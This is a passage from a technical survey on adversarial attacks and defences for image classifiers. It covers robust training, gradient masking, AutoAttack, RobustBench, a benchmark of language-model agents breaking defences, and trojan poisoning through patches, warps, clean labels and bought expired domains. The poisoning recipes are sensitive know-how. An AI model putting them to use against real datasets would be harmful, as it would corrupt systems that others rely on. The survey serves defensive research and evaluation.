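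PAT's gain in UA2 is also smaller against a stronger baseline. The main text compares PAT's 26.2% with a baseline of 22.6%, but the best L2-trained network in the appendix scored 25.0%. That reduces PAT's lead to 1.2 points, though it also has 3.4 points more clean accuracy. Adding variation regularization raises UA2 by another 3.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points. These results fit the objection about overlap, since PAT had a large advantage on attacks close to its own training set and a small one on a suite in which most attacks are further away. They don't prove it, because UA2 is an average and PAT's largest advantage was in union accuracy.

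### Updating a classifier as attacks appear

All of these methods train a classifier once, in the hope that it will withstand later attacks. In practice, a company can update its classifier when someone publishes a new attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies this situation. The defender starts with one known attack, learns of others over time, and has a grace period to respond after each discovery. The questions are then how badly a new attack hurts the classifier before the update, how long the update takes, and whether the classifier stays robust to the older attacks.

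Fine-tuning on the new attack, which means training the existing network a little further, is quick but tends to erase earlier robustness. The proposed remedy is another penalty on the class scores $h$:

$$\lambda\,\max_{\tilde x\in C(x)}\|h(\tilde x)-h(x)\|_2.$$

Training averages this over the pictures $x$, where $C(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ allowed by the attack currently used in training. The penalty is similar to variation regularization but measures the distance from the clean picture's scores, so the search involves one altered picture instead of two. A theorem bounds the difference in loss between two attacks by the sum of how far each can move the scores. Unlike the earlier bound, it doesn't require one attack's set of changes to contain the other's, but it still depends on how far the unseen attack can move the scores.

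In the main experiment, a CIFAR-10 classifier trains first on L2 attacks and then on StAdv, L∞ and ReColor in turn. Some updates use only the newest attack. Others also replay older ones, choosing one attack per batch and favouring those that currently cause the most errors. The table shows accuracy in per cent under all four attacks, including those the classifier hasn't trained on yet.

| Stage | Update and penalty | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColor | Union of four |
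|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No penalty | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| Start | Penalty | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| After StAdv | Newest only | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| After StAdv | Newest only, penalty | 62.2 | 61.5 | 21.4 | 70.9 | 21.1 |
| After all four | Newest only | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |
| After all four | Newest only, penalty | 61.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 69.3 | 19.2 |
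| After all four | Replay | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 |
| After all four | Replay, penalty | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |

The penalty reduces forgetting, but replay reduces it more. Without replay, the penalised classifier ends with a lower union accuracy (19.2%) than it had before its first update (31.3%). Even with replay, three updates raise union accuracy only 3.6 points above 31.3%. So most of the benefit comes from the penalty in the initial training, before the defender knows about the other attacks. The penalty at that stage lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points and doubles the initial training time.

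Each update with replay and the penalty took about three hours, and the whole sequence took 27 hours. Training a new network on the worst of the four attacks took 61 hours and gave slightly higher union accuracy (37.4%) but lower clean accuracy (84.3%, against 87.6% with updating). On CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than updating, so updating is mainly useful for saving time.

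The starting classifier looks much less secure in a broader test of twelve attacks. With L2 training and a weaker penalty ($\lambda=0.5$ instead of 1), its union accuracy was 5.9%, compared with 0.1% without the penalty. Replacing the search for the worst picture with random noise worked about as well at this stage (6.2%). In later updates, however, random noise often lowered union accuracy, while the penalty with a search usually raised it, by up to 8.7 points in a test of 144 pairs of attacks.

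### Rejecting suspicious pictures

A classifier can also abstain on some inputs. Dai and colleagues mention confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele introduced in 2020, as a way to extend L∞ training to larger and different L_p attacks by this means. During training, the label of an altered picture shifts from the correct class towards equal probabilities for all classes as the change grows. The network learns to be less confident the further a picture is from a clean one, ideally even beyond the training limit. In use, it rejects any picture whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold on clean pictures, for example to keep 99% of those the network classifies correctly, and so needs no knowledge of the attack.

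Robust accuracy is ambiguous for a classifier that can reject pictures. Suppose it receives 100 attacked pictures, rejects 60, classifies 30 correctly and gets 10 wrong. Its accuracy is 30% if a rejection counts as a failure and 75% among the pictures it accepts, and it avoids a wrong answer 90% of the time. Because a system could avoid every wrong answer by rejecting everything, researchers need to report how many clean pictures it rejects alongside how many attacked pictures it accepts and gets wrong. Whether a rejection does harm depends on the use. A content moderation system can pass the picture to a person, but a self-driving car approaching a junction doesn't have time to do that.

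Some defenders leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate detector that labels each picture as clean or attacked. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small detector, which first reduces a picture to 51 numbers. Nine describe its spatial frequencies, 39 describe the strength and direction of its brightness gradients, two describe its edges and texture, and one measures how far the picture lies from a reference set of normal pictures. A simple classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then uses these numbers to label the picture. The detector doesn't need access to the network it protects.

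The detector was right on 97.8% to 99.75% of pictures when it was tested on the same attack it was trained on, and on 86.2% to 99.6% when the test attack was different. The experiment used the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake) and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial pictures. The first two are closely related, so detecting one after training on the other is weak evidence that the detector would work on visible attacks such as fog or stickers.

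High accuracy can also be less useful when attacks are rare, because most alarms can be false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pictures are attacked and a detector is right on 99% of clean pictures and 99% of attacked ones. It catches about 10 attacks and raises about 100 false alarms. At 86% on both, it would catch eight or nine attacks and raise about 1,400 false alarms. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors divide between clean and attacked pictures, so detectors need a separate rate for each.

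### Patches the detector has not seen

Printed patches are closer to what a real attacker might use, and detectors do much worse on unfamiliar ones. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted each of ten ready-made adversarial patches onto 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each patch, they trained detectors on clean pictures and pictures with that patch, then tested them on the other nine patches. Each detector combined features from an existing network with a simple classifier.

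On familiar patches, the best detector used features from VGG16, a convolutional network, and was right on 99.3% of COCO pictures and 99.0% of ImageNet pictures. On unseen patches, the best combination, a vision transformer with a linear classifier, reached only 79.9% and 76.9%, where chance is 50%. The classifier that did best on familiar patches was among those that lost the most accuracy on unseen ones, so accuracy on familiar patches would have been a poor basis for choosing a detector.

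With the transformer and the linear classifier, average accuracy on unseen COCO patches also depended on the training patch, ranging from 73% to 86%. Adding natural-looking noise to the test pictures lowered accuracy by a further five or six points. Adding noise to the training pictures didn't help, and for the best training patch it reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 79.8%.

The value of such a detector depends on the classifier it protects. The patches reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.1% to 29.8%, but a vision transformer's only from 85.1% to 82.7%. For that transformer, false alarms on clean pictures could easily do more harm than the patches. The comparison somewhat favours the transformer, because the patches' designers optimised them against three older convolutional networks, including ResNet-18. None of the patches was designed to evade a detector, so the figures of 77% to 80% apply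 only to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to evade it.

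## Attempts to break published defences

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper limit, because a classifier may still fail on pictures where the attack finds no damaging change. If damaging changes exist for 70 of 100 pictures and a weak search finds them for only 40, the score is 60% instead of 30%. Even a competent search misses some. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists scores for robust ImageNet classifiers under a long run of PGD and under AutoAttack, at the same L∞ limit. The scores under AutoAttack are typically 2 to 6 points lower, and some models rank differently. One network leads another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trails it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

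### Gradient masking

A defence can seem far more robust than it is if it disrupts the attack's search for damaging changes to an image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient, so a defence can stop it by making the gradient useless, even though the damaging changes still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A toy classifier reads one pixel value, $x$, and answers "dog" if the score $0.45-x$ is positive. A dog picture has $x=0.44$, and the attacker may change $x$ by up to 0.03. The gradient shows that raising $x$ lowers the score, so PGD moves $x$ to 0.47, where the score is −0.02 and the answer is wrong.

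A defence that rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth before classification changes 0.44 to 0.4, which gives a score of 0.05. A tiny change in $x$ doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD never moves if it starts from the picture itself. Measured robust accuracy on this picture goes from 0% to 100%. But an attacker can still fool the classifier with 0.47, which rounds to 0.5 and gives a score of −0.05.

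Against a defence that uses rounding, an adaptive attacker can apply the rounding when computing the classifier's output and ignore it when computing the gradient. The attacker can then use the gradient to guide the search again. Against a defence that adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random runs. Neither method works on every defence, so an attacker usually has to study how a defence works before attacking it.

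### Defences that failed a second test

Many published defences turned out to rely on this effect. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that broke eight defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020, and puts the total at over thirty peer-reviewed defences. It lists masked gradients as the most common reason for false claims of robustness. By 2020, many designers knew about the problem and tried adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. Croce and colleagues point out that outsiders still broke several of these defences with better attacks. A designer's failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that it is robust, even after an honest attempt.

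The late-2020 leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* shows roughly how much attacks weakened published defences. The figures are percentages for CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Defence | Published | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | ICLR 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| k-winners-take-all | ICLR 2020 | 79.28 | 18.50 |
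| Restricting the hidden space | ICCV 2019 | 89.16 | 0.28 |
| Jacobian regularisation | ICLR 2020 | 93.79 | 0.26 |
| None | – | 94.78 | 0.00 |

Reviewers at ICLR and ICCV, both leading conferences, had not caught these failures. Plain adversarial training held up much better than newer and more elaborate methods.

A defence that scores near zero may still have made damaging changes rarer, because one such change per picture is enough to produce that score. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) estimated how common damaging changes are around each picture by running modified PGD attacks along randomly chosen directions. Most of the broken defences had not made them any rarer. Many improvements at the top of the rankings came from removing a few remaining damaging changes around pictures that were already almost robust, which casts some doubt on the progress there.

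### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack is an attempt to get a reliable score without designing a new attack for every defence. Its four attacks run in this order:

1. PGD with an automatically adjusted step size, using the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, a black-box search that uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

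The second loss deals with a simple form of gradient masking. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 6, 4 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying the scores by 50 gives 300, 200 and 50, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that a computer typically rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero. The second loss divides the gap between the correct class and the best wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. This ratio is $2/5=0.4$ before the multiplication and $100/250=0.4$ after it, so the search still has a gradient to follow.

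In a demonstration, Croce and colleagues attack a well-known robust network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classifies 46 of the clean images correctly. The first attack makes it misclassify 19 of those, and the second makes it misclassify one of the remaining 27, which leaves a robust accuracy of 52%. Ordinary PGD had left it at 58%.

Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it usually breaks few images that the gradient-based attacks missed. If it succeeds where they failed, that suggests the defence is masking its gradients. This happened with k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack cut this to 18.5%, with Square Attack responsible for more than 10 points of the drop. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy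 fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

### What RobustBench leaves out

RobustBench tests submitted models with AutoAttack independently of their designers. It also invites outsiders to try other attacks, and records the lower score if one of them reduces a model's accuracy further. It excludes three kinds of classifier to keep these scores reliable.

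Gradient-based attacks are ineffective against classifiers with zero gradients, like the rounding example. Attacks that don't use gradients are generally weaker, and tailored substitutes are hard to standardise.

Randomised classifiers may give different answers for the same image on different runs, so robust accuracy has to be defined differently and the gradients are noisy. Averaging over many runs often helps the attacker, but it isn't always enough.

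Some classifiers solve an optimisation problem for every image they receive, for instance to clean it up before classifying it. Computing a gradient through all the steps of that optimisation is very difficult or takes a huge amount of computation.

Croce and colleagues argue that the excluded types of defence often make attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust, but they accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, since a good defence of an excluded type would not appear on it. The reason for the exclusions also applies outside the benchmark, so a high AutoAttack score reported in a paper for a randomised defence warrants the same caution.

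### The leading entries

Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. The table shows some of the top models from RobustBench's own list, which omits a few that appear only on the website. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Pictures and limit | Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 73.10 |
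| | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| | MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| | Swin-L, from a 2023 comparison | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| | MixedNUTS | 81.48 | 58.50 |

In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ limit had 65.87% robust accuracy, and the best result has since risen by about eight percentage points. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has lower robust accuracy than the leading models but makes fewer errors on clean images.

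MeanSparse shows why even these scores are provisional. It modifies an already trained robust network by suppressing small variations in its hidden features around their mean. Under AutoAttack alone, it comes first in Bunzel's comparison, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. RobustBench lists it at 73.10% and 58.92%, presumably because another attack succeeded more often. All six MeanSparse models in the list score lower than an unmodified robust network of the same architecture. The list gives no reason, but gradient masking is plausible because a function has zero gradient wherever it flattens small variations.

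### Purifying pictures with a diffusion model

A defender can also try to remove the attacker's change before the picture reaches the classifier. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, seem well suited to this. DiffPure, a 2022 method, first adds random noise to the incoming picture $x$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,z,$$

where $z$ is standard normal noise and $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. With pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1 and $a=0.9$, an L∞ change of 8/255 shrinks to about 0.06 per value, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The noise drowns the attacker's change, and the diffusion model replaces both with details typical of real pictures.

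The defence is appealing against unseen attacks because neither network has trained on any attack, so it is not tied to a particular norm. As with randomized smoothing, though, this argument works best for changes that the noise can hide, and noise cannot hide a sticker or a bold coloured shape.

DiffPure is also very hard to test because it is random and the attacker has to follow the gradient through a long chain of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Early tests approximated that gradient. Other researchers later computed it more accurately, averaged it over repeated runs, and found much lower robust accuracy than first reported. A 2022 study cited by Carlini, Rando and colleagues also broke nine related defences that adapt at test time.

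These results are consistent with the idea that a defence need not train on the attack, but they show that the early scores are unreliable and do not justify preferring purification to adversarial training. A fair comparison needs an attack on the whole system, including the noise.

### Automating the attacks

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason weak defences can go unchallenged. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can carry out these attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with a crawl of more than 600,000 papers and narrowed it to 51 implementations, from 46 papers, that had public code they could get running. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course, written to be easy to analyse. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it was on the clean images.

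The agent works in four stages. It gets the defended classifier to run, makes it possible to compute a gradient, tries a single gradient step, and then extends this to a repeated search. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 18 of the 24 exercises. For the real research code, the paper's figure is 9 of 51 in one place and 6 of 51 in others. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent did better on the real code (11 of 51) but worse on the exercises (13 of 24).

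Most of the agents' failures to break defences in real code had little to do with robustness, and often happened because the code was awkward to work with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, and obtained gradients for 22. The single-step attack worked on 13 and the repeated search on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't contain.

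These results are from March 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so the numbers are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now. Success is easy to verify because anyone can run the classifier on the altered pictures and count the errors. A designer can therefore use such an agent to test a defence before publication, which already cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in 2025. But according to the benchmark paper, a successful attack on one implementation doesn't prove that the method itself is broken, because the implementation may have used poor settings or a simplified version of the method.

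### Looking for the smallest damaging change

AutoAttack tests one attack size at a time. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) instead use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to each picture that makes the network misclassify it. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest change found for picture $x$, robust accuracy at any limit $\varepsilon$ is the share of pictures with $d(x)>\varepsilon$, so one set of searches gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$.

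The curves of robust accuracy against the limit on pixel changes can cross for two models. Suppose the smallest changes that cause a misclassification on five pictures, in units of 1/255, are 3, 3, 9, 9 and 9 for model A, and 5, 5, 5, 20 and 20 for model B. At a limit of 4, A has 60% robust accuracy and B has 100%. At 8, A has 60% and B has 40%. At 10, A has 0% and B still has 40%. A leaderboard based only on a limit of 8 would rank A first.

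Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack at ten attack sizes. Under L2 attacks, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the robustness ranking. Under L∞ attacks, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

No single minimum-norm attack is best on every picture, so Scionis and colleagues combine several and keep the smallest change that any of them finds. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to whichever attack improves the result most per query, until it reaches a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

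At AutoAttack's usual limits and the largest budget, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 test models under L2, on 10 under L1 and on 5 under L∞. Under L∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. The combination's largest gains were on networks that had not trained on the norm being tested. One ImageNet network trained on L∞ attacks had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack's L2 attacks and 15.5% under the combination. For the four CIFAR-10 networks trained on L2 alone, the two methods differed by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack therefore seems more likely to overstate robustness to a norm not seen in training than to one that was.

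Scionis and colleagues compare models without choosing a limit. They divide the area under each model's curve by the area for a hypothetical model that does as well on each image as the best tested model for that image. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L∞, with 87.7%, scored 54.2% under L2 and 25.5% under L1. These scores depend on which models and attacks are included in the comparison.

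The method does not replace AutoAttack for suspicious defences. All the attacks in the pool need gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks don't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients. The pool would need an attack like Square Attack to expose k-winners-take-all.

### Certificates

A certificate, unlike a failed attack, proves that no change within a stated set can alter the classifier's answer on a particular picture. If 40% of test pictures are both classified correctly and certified, and the best attack leaves 60% classified correctly, the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 60%. Croce and colleagues leave certified lower limits out of their scores because these limits are especially loose for networks not trained for certification.

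Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of a picture, provides one kind of certificate. Let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $p$ be a lower limit, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. Then no change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in L2 length can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius $R$ is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. Since $p$ comes from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

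This certificate covers every L2 attack up to that length, and gradient masking can't affect it. Covering other norms is harder. An L∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 picture can have an L2 length of 1.74. Certifying against all such changes with the same noise would require the classifier to give the same answer for about 99.98% of noisy copies. More noise lowers that requirement but makes the pictures harder to classify.

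A certificate helps against an unseen attack only if the attack stays within the certified set. Rotating a picture by a few degrees, or adding snow or a sticker, can easily change it by more than 0.64 in L2 distance. Researchers can certify against some of these changes, but only after describing them mathematically, which a defender can't do for a truly new kind of attack.

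## Experiments that plant trojans in image classifiers

To study trojans, researchers act as the attacker during training. They plant a trojan with a trigger they choose and then measure how well it works. Such an experiment can show that an attacker with a given kind of access could succeed, but it doesn't show that anyone is attempting such an attack.

### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only add or alter some of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition systems, assuming the attacker knows neither the network nor the rest of the training set. About 50 poisoned pictures among roughly 600,000, or less than 0.01%, gave an ASR above 90%. They had in mind an insider on a data collection team, but strangers have similar access when a company trains on pictures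 scraped from the web.

An attacker who runs the training can do much more. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg consider a customer who sends a network design to an outside company and accepts the trained network if it is accurate enough on a private test set. The company can't change the design, but it can poison as much of the data as it likes, change the training settings or set parameters by hand.

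When someone downloads a finished model, an attacker may control its weights. Abbasi and colleagues describe tampered model files, poisoned encoders (networks that turn pictures into features that other people use to build classifiers) and attacks that flip single bits in a computer's memory. Inspecting the training data may not reveal these attacks.

### Scoring a planted trojan

A planted trojan succeeds if the network stays accurate on clean images and the attack success rate (ASR) is high on images from outside the target class. Both figures need to be compared with those from a control network trained the same way on unaltered data. Without that control, researchers can't tell how many errors come from the trojan and how many from the trigger covering part of the image.

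Gu and colleagues planted trojans in a detector for US traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. In one version, a yellow square made the network choose a random wrong class, and accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%. The square also lowered the accuracy of a network without the trojan from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the sticker itself accounted for about 8 points of the drop.

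In another version, the trigger turned stop signs into speed-limit signs. The table gives percentages.

| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | ASR on stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Average clean accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on real speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 4 to 12 points. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop.

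Researchers commonly poison 1% to 10% of the training images, though a patch attack can work with far fewer. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the patch attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with 75 of the 50,000 training images poisoned (0.15%).

### Patches and blended patterns

One formula describes the two simplest kinds of trigger. If $t$ is the trigger pattern and $m$ is a mask with values from 0 to 1, the poisoned picture is

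$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching pixel values. For a patch, $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. For a blended trigger, $m$ has the same small value everywhere. With $m=0.1$, a pixel value of 0.6 and a pattern value of 1 give 0.64, so the pattern lies faintly over the whole picture.

A patch is easy to see and can leave clear traces in the features. Gu and colleagues found that three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network responded only when the trigger was present. With a blended pattern, a defender has no single region to look for.

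Patches can also work on physical objects. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used only one sign, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would work from a moving car.

### Warping and triggers that change with the picture

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, add nothing to the picture and bend it slightly instead. They make the trigger as follows.

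1. Lay a 4 × 4 grid of points over the picture and give each point a random shift.
2. Scale the shifts to a chosen average strength.
3. Interpolate between the points to get a smooth shift for every pixel, and keep the shifts within the picture's borders.
4. Apply the same shifts to every poisoned picture and label it as the target class.

Networks trained this way learned tiny pixel artefacts instead of the warp, and an existing detector caught them. So Nguyen and Tran warped another 20% of the pictures in varying, random ways and kept their correct labels, which forced the network to learn the particular warp. With a poison rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.15% and the attack success rate was 99.55%. In BackdoorBench, a network of the same kind without a trojan reaches about 94% accuracy. The attacker must control the whole training process.

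Nguyen and Tran also explained to 40 people how each attack worked, then asked them to pick out the altered pictures among 50 traffic signs. In the test of the warp, participants misjudged 28% of all the pictures, altered and unaltered together, compared with at most 7.7% for four other triggers, including patches and blended patterns. The warp is therefore much harder to see than the other triggers, but participants still caught 61% of the warped pictures, so the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title overstates the result.

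Unlike the warp, which is the same for every picture, a sample-specific trigger changes with the picture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes one such attack, in which one network generates the pattern and another sets its shape and position. Another attack uses a network to hide a short string of text in the picture as faint noise. According to Abbasi and colleagues, sample-specific triggers can't be reused on other pictures, which weakens defences that try to reconstruct one fixed pattern.

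### Keeping the labels correct

The attacks above are dirty-label attacks: the attacker adds the trigger to pictures from other classes and labels them as the target class. The wrong labels can make the poisoned pictures easier to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures, then used it to rank 50,000 training pictures by how badly their labels fitted. Of the 100 poisoned pictures in the training set, about 20 were among the 300 most suspicious, many more than chance would give.

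In a clean-label attack, every poisoned picture keeps its correct label. Simply adding a patch to pictures of the target class doesn't work well. Even when Turner and colleagues patched a quarter of a class's pictures, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. The network can already recognise a bird by its shape, so training does little to make it associate the patch with "bird".

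They solved this by making the poisoned pictures harder for a classifier to recognise. They ran PGD against a separate network to alter each bird picture, which still looked like a bird to a person, and then added the patch. The network trained on these pictures now had to rely on the patch. The changes had an L2 norm of up to 1.18, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is more than twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. With 75 such pictures, ASR exceeded 50% for half the target classes.

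A clearly visible patch would still look odd, so the experiments also tested a faint one, repeated in all four corners to survive random cropping and flipping during training. The attack required adding the faint patch to about 300 pictures, or 0.6% of the training set. At test time, the attacker could use a fully visible version, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100% wherever the faint patch's ASR had exceeded 20%.

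*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) concludes that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poison rate and reach a lower ASR. *Narcissus* (2022) is a partial exception, because it poisons only 0.05% of the training set and requires only example pictures from the target class. Another variant, described in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), hides the trigger until test time. The attacker slightly changes pictures of the target class so that their features resemble those of pictures with the trigger. Someone who inspects the training set sees correct labels and no visible trigger.

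### Objects already in the photographs

An attacker may not need to edit any pictures. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large photograph collection, for objects that often appear alongside others, such as jeans, chain-link fences and chairs. If jeans are the trigger, the attacker takes photographs in which jeans appear with a guitar, a motorcycle or a horse and changes only the labels.

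These triggers are hard to spot because nothing in the photograph is artificial, and anyone can use them by placing the object in front of a camera. But they are less effective than digital patterns. With a poison rate of 20% on ten classes from Open Images, the trojaned networks had 72% clean accuracy and 68% ASR, while the control had 79% and 0%. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect might well reject a network that was 7 points worse.

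Common objects can also set off the trojan by accident. Wenger and colleagues excluded triggers such as human hands and eyes for this reason. Jeans would have the same problem as a trigger in many real uses.

### Planting by fine-tuning

Training a large network from scratch for every experiment takes a lot of compute, so many researchers take a network pretrained on clean data and fine-tune it on poisoned data. Wenger and colleagues, for example, retrained only the last layers of a network trained on ImageNet. This matches an attack in which someone downloads a good model, adds a trojan and uploads the result.

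The shortcut is less faithful to a trojan that enters through scraped pretraining data. In pretraining, the network is trained on the trigger while its basic features are still forming. The trigger usually appears in a tiny share of the images, and the owner may later fine-tune the network on clean data. With the shortcut, the basic features already exist, and the poisoned images come last and often make up a large share of the data. A trojan planted this way might affect fewer layers and be easier to remove. It might also look stronger than a real one because no later training has weakened it. None of these experiments plants the same trojan both ways, so the size of any difference is unknown.

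Gu and colleagues tested whether a trojan survives later training on clean data. They kept the convolutional layers of a trojaned US traffic-sign network and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network had 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network trained without the trojan had 72.7% and 70.2%. The trojan survived, but it was much weaker than in the US network. The attacker can strengthen it beforehand by multiplying the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger. With a factor of 20, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%.

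### Poisoning web-scale datasets

Most experiments assume that the attacker can get poisoned pictures into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how this could happen. Large collections such as LAION-400M, with about 400 million captioned pictures, are often lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses.

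Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, by spending $60 a year on domains that host them. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose pictures already have useful captions. To test whether controlling the pictures is enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a network from scratch to match pictures with captions. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the network misclassify one chosen picture.

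This is real pretraining with a realistic amount of poison, but it isn't a trojan in the usual sense, because the attack targets a particular picture and has no trigger that can be added to others. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work that planted triggers in similar networks at very low poison rates, but the attacker in that work could also write the captions.

They also point out that an attacker who poisons an uncurated dataset has little need for stealth, since nobody looks through hundreds of millions of pictures. Clean labels and invisible triggers matter more when the dataset is smaller and people check it, or when someone will see the picture at test time.

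Dataset maintainers can prevent this attack by publishing each picture's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks. However, users who check the hashes also lose pictures that a website has only resized or recompressed.

### Vision transformers

Most early trojan experiments used convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead divides the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. Its layers pass information between tokens, and an extra token typically collects the information used to classify the image.

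Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for the trojan inside such networks. They took $n$ pictures with and without the trigger and averaged the difference between the two versions at each layer $l$:

$$r^l=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(x_{t,i}^l-x_i^l\big).$$

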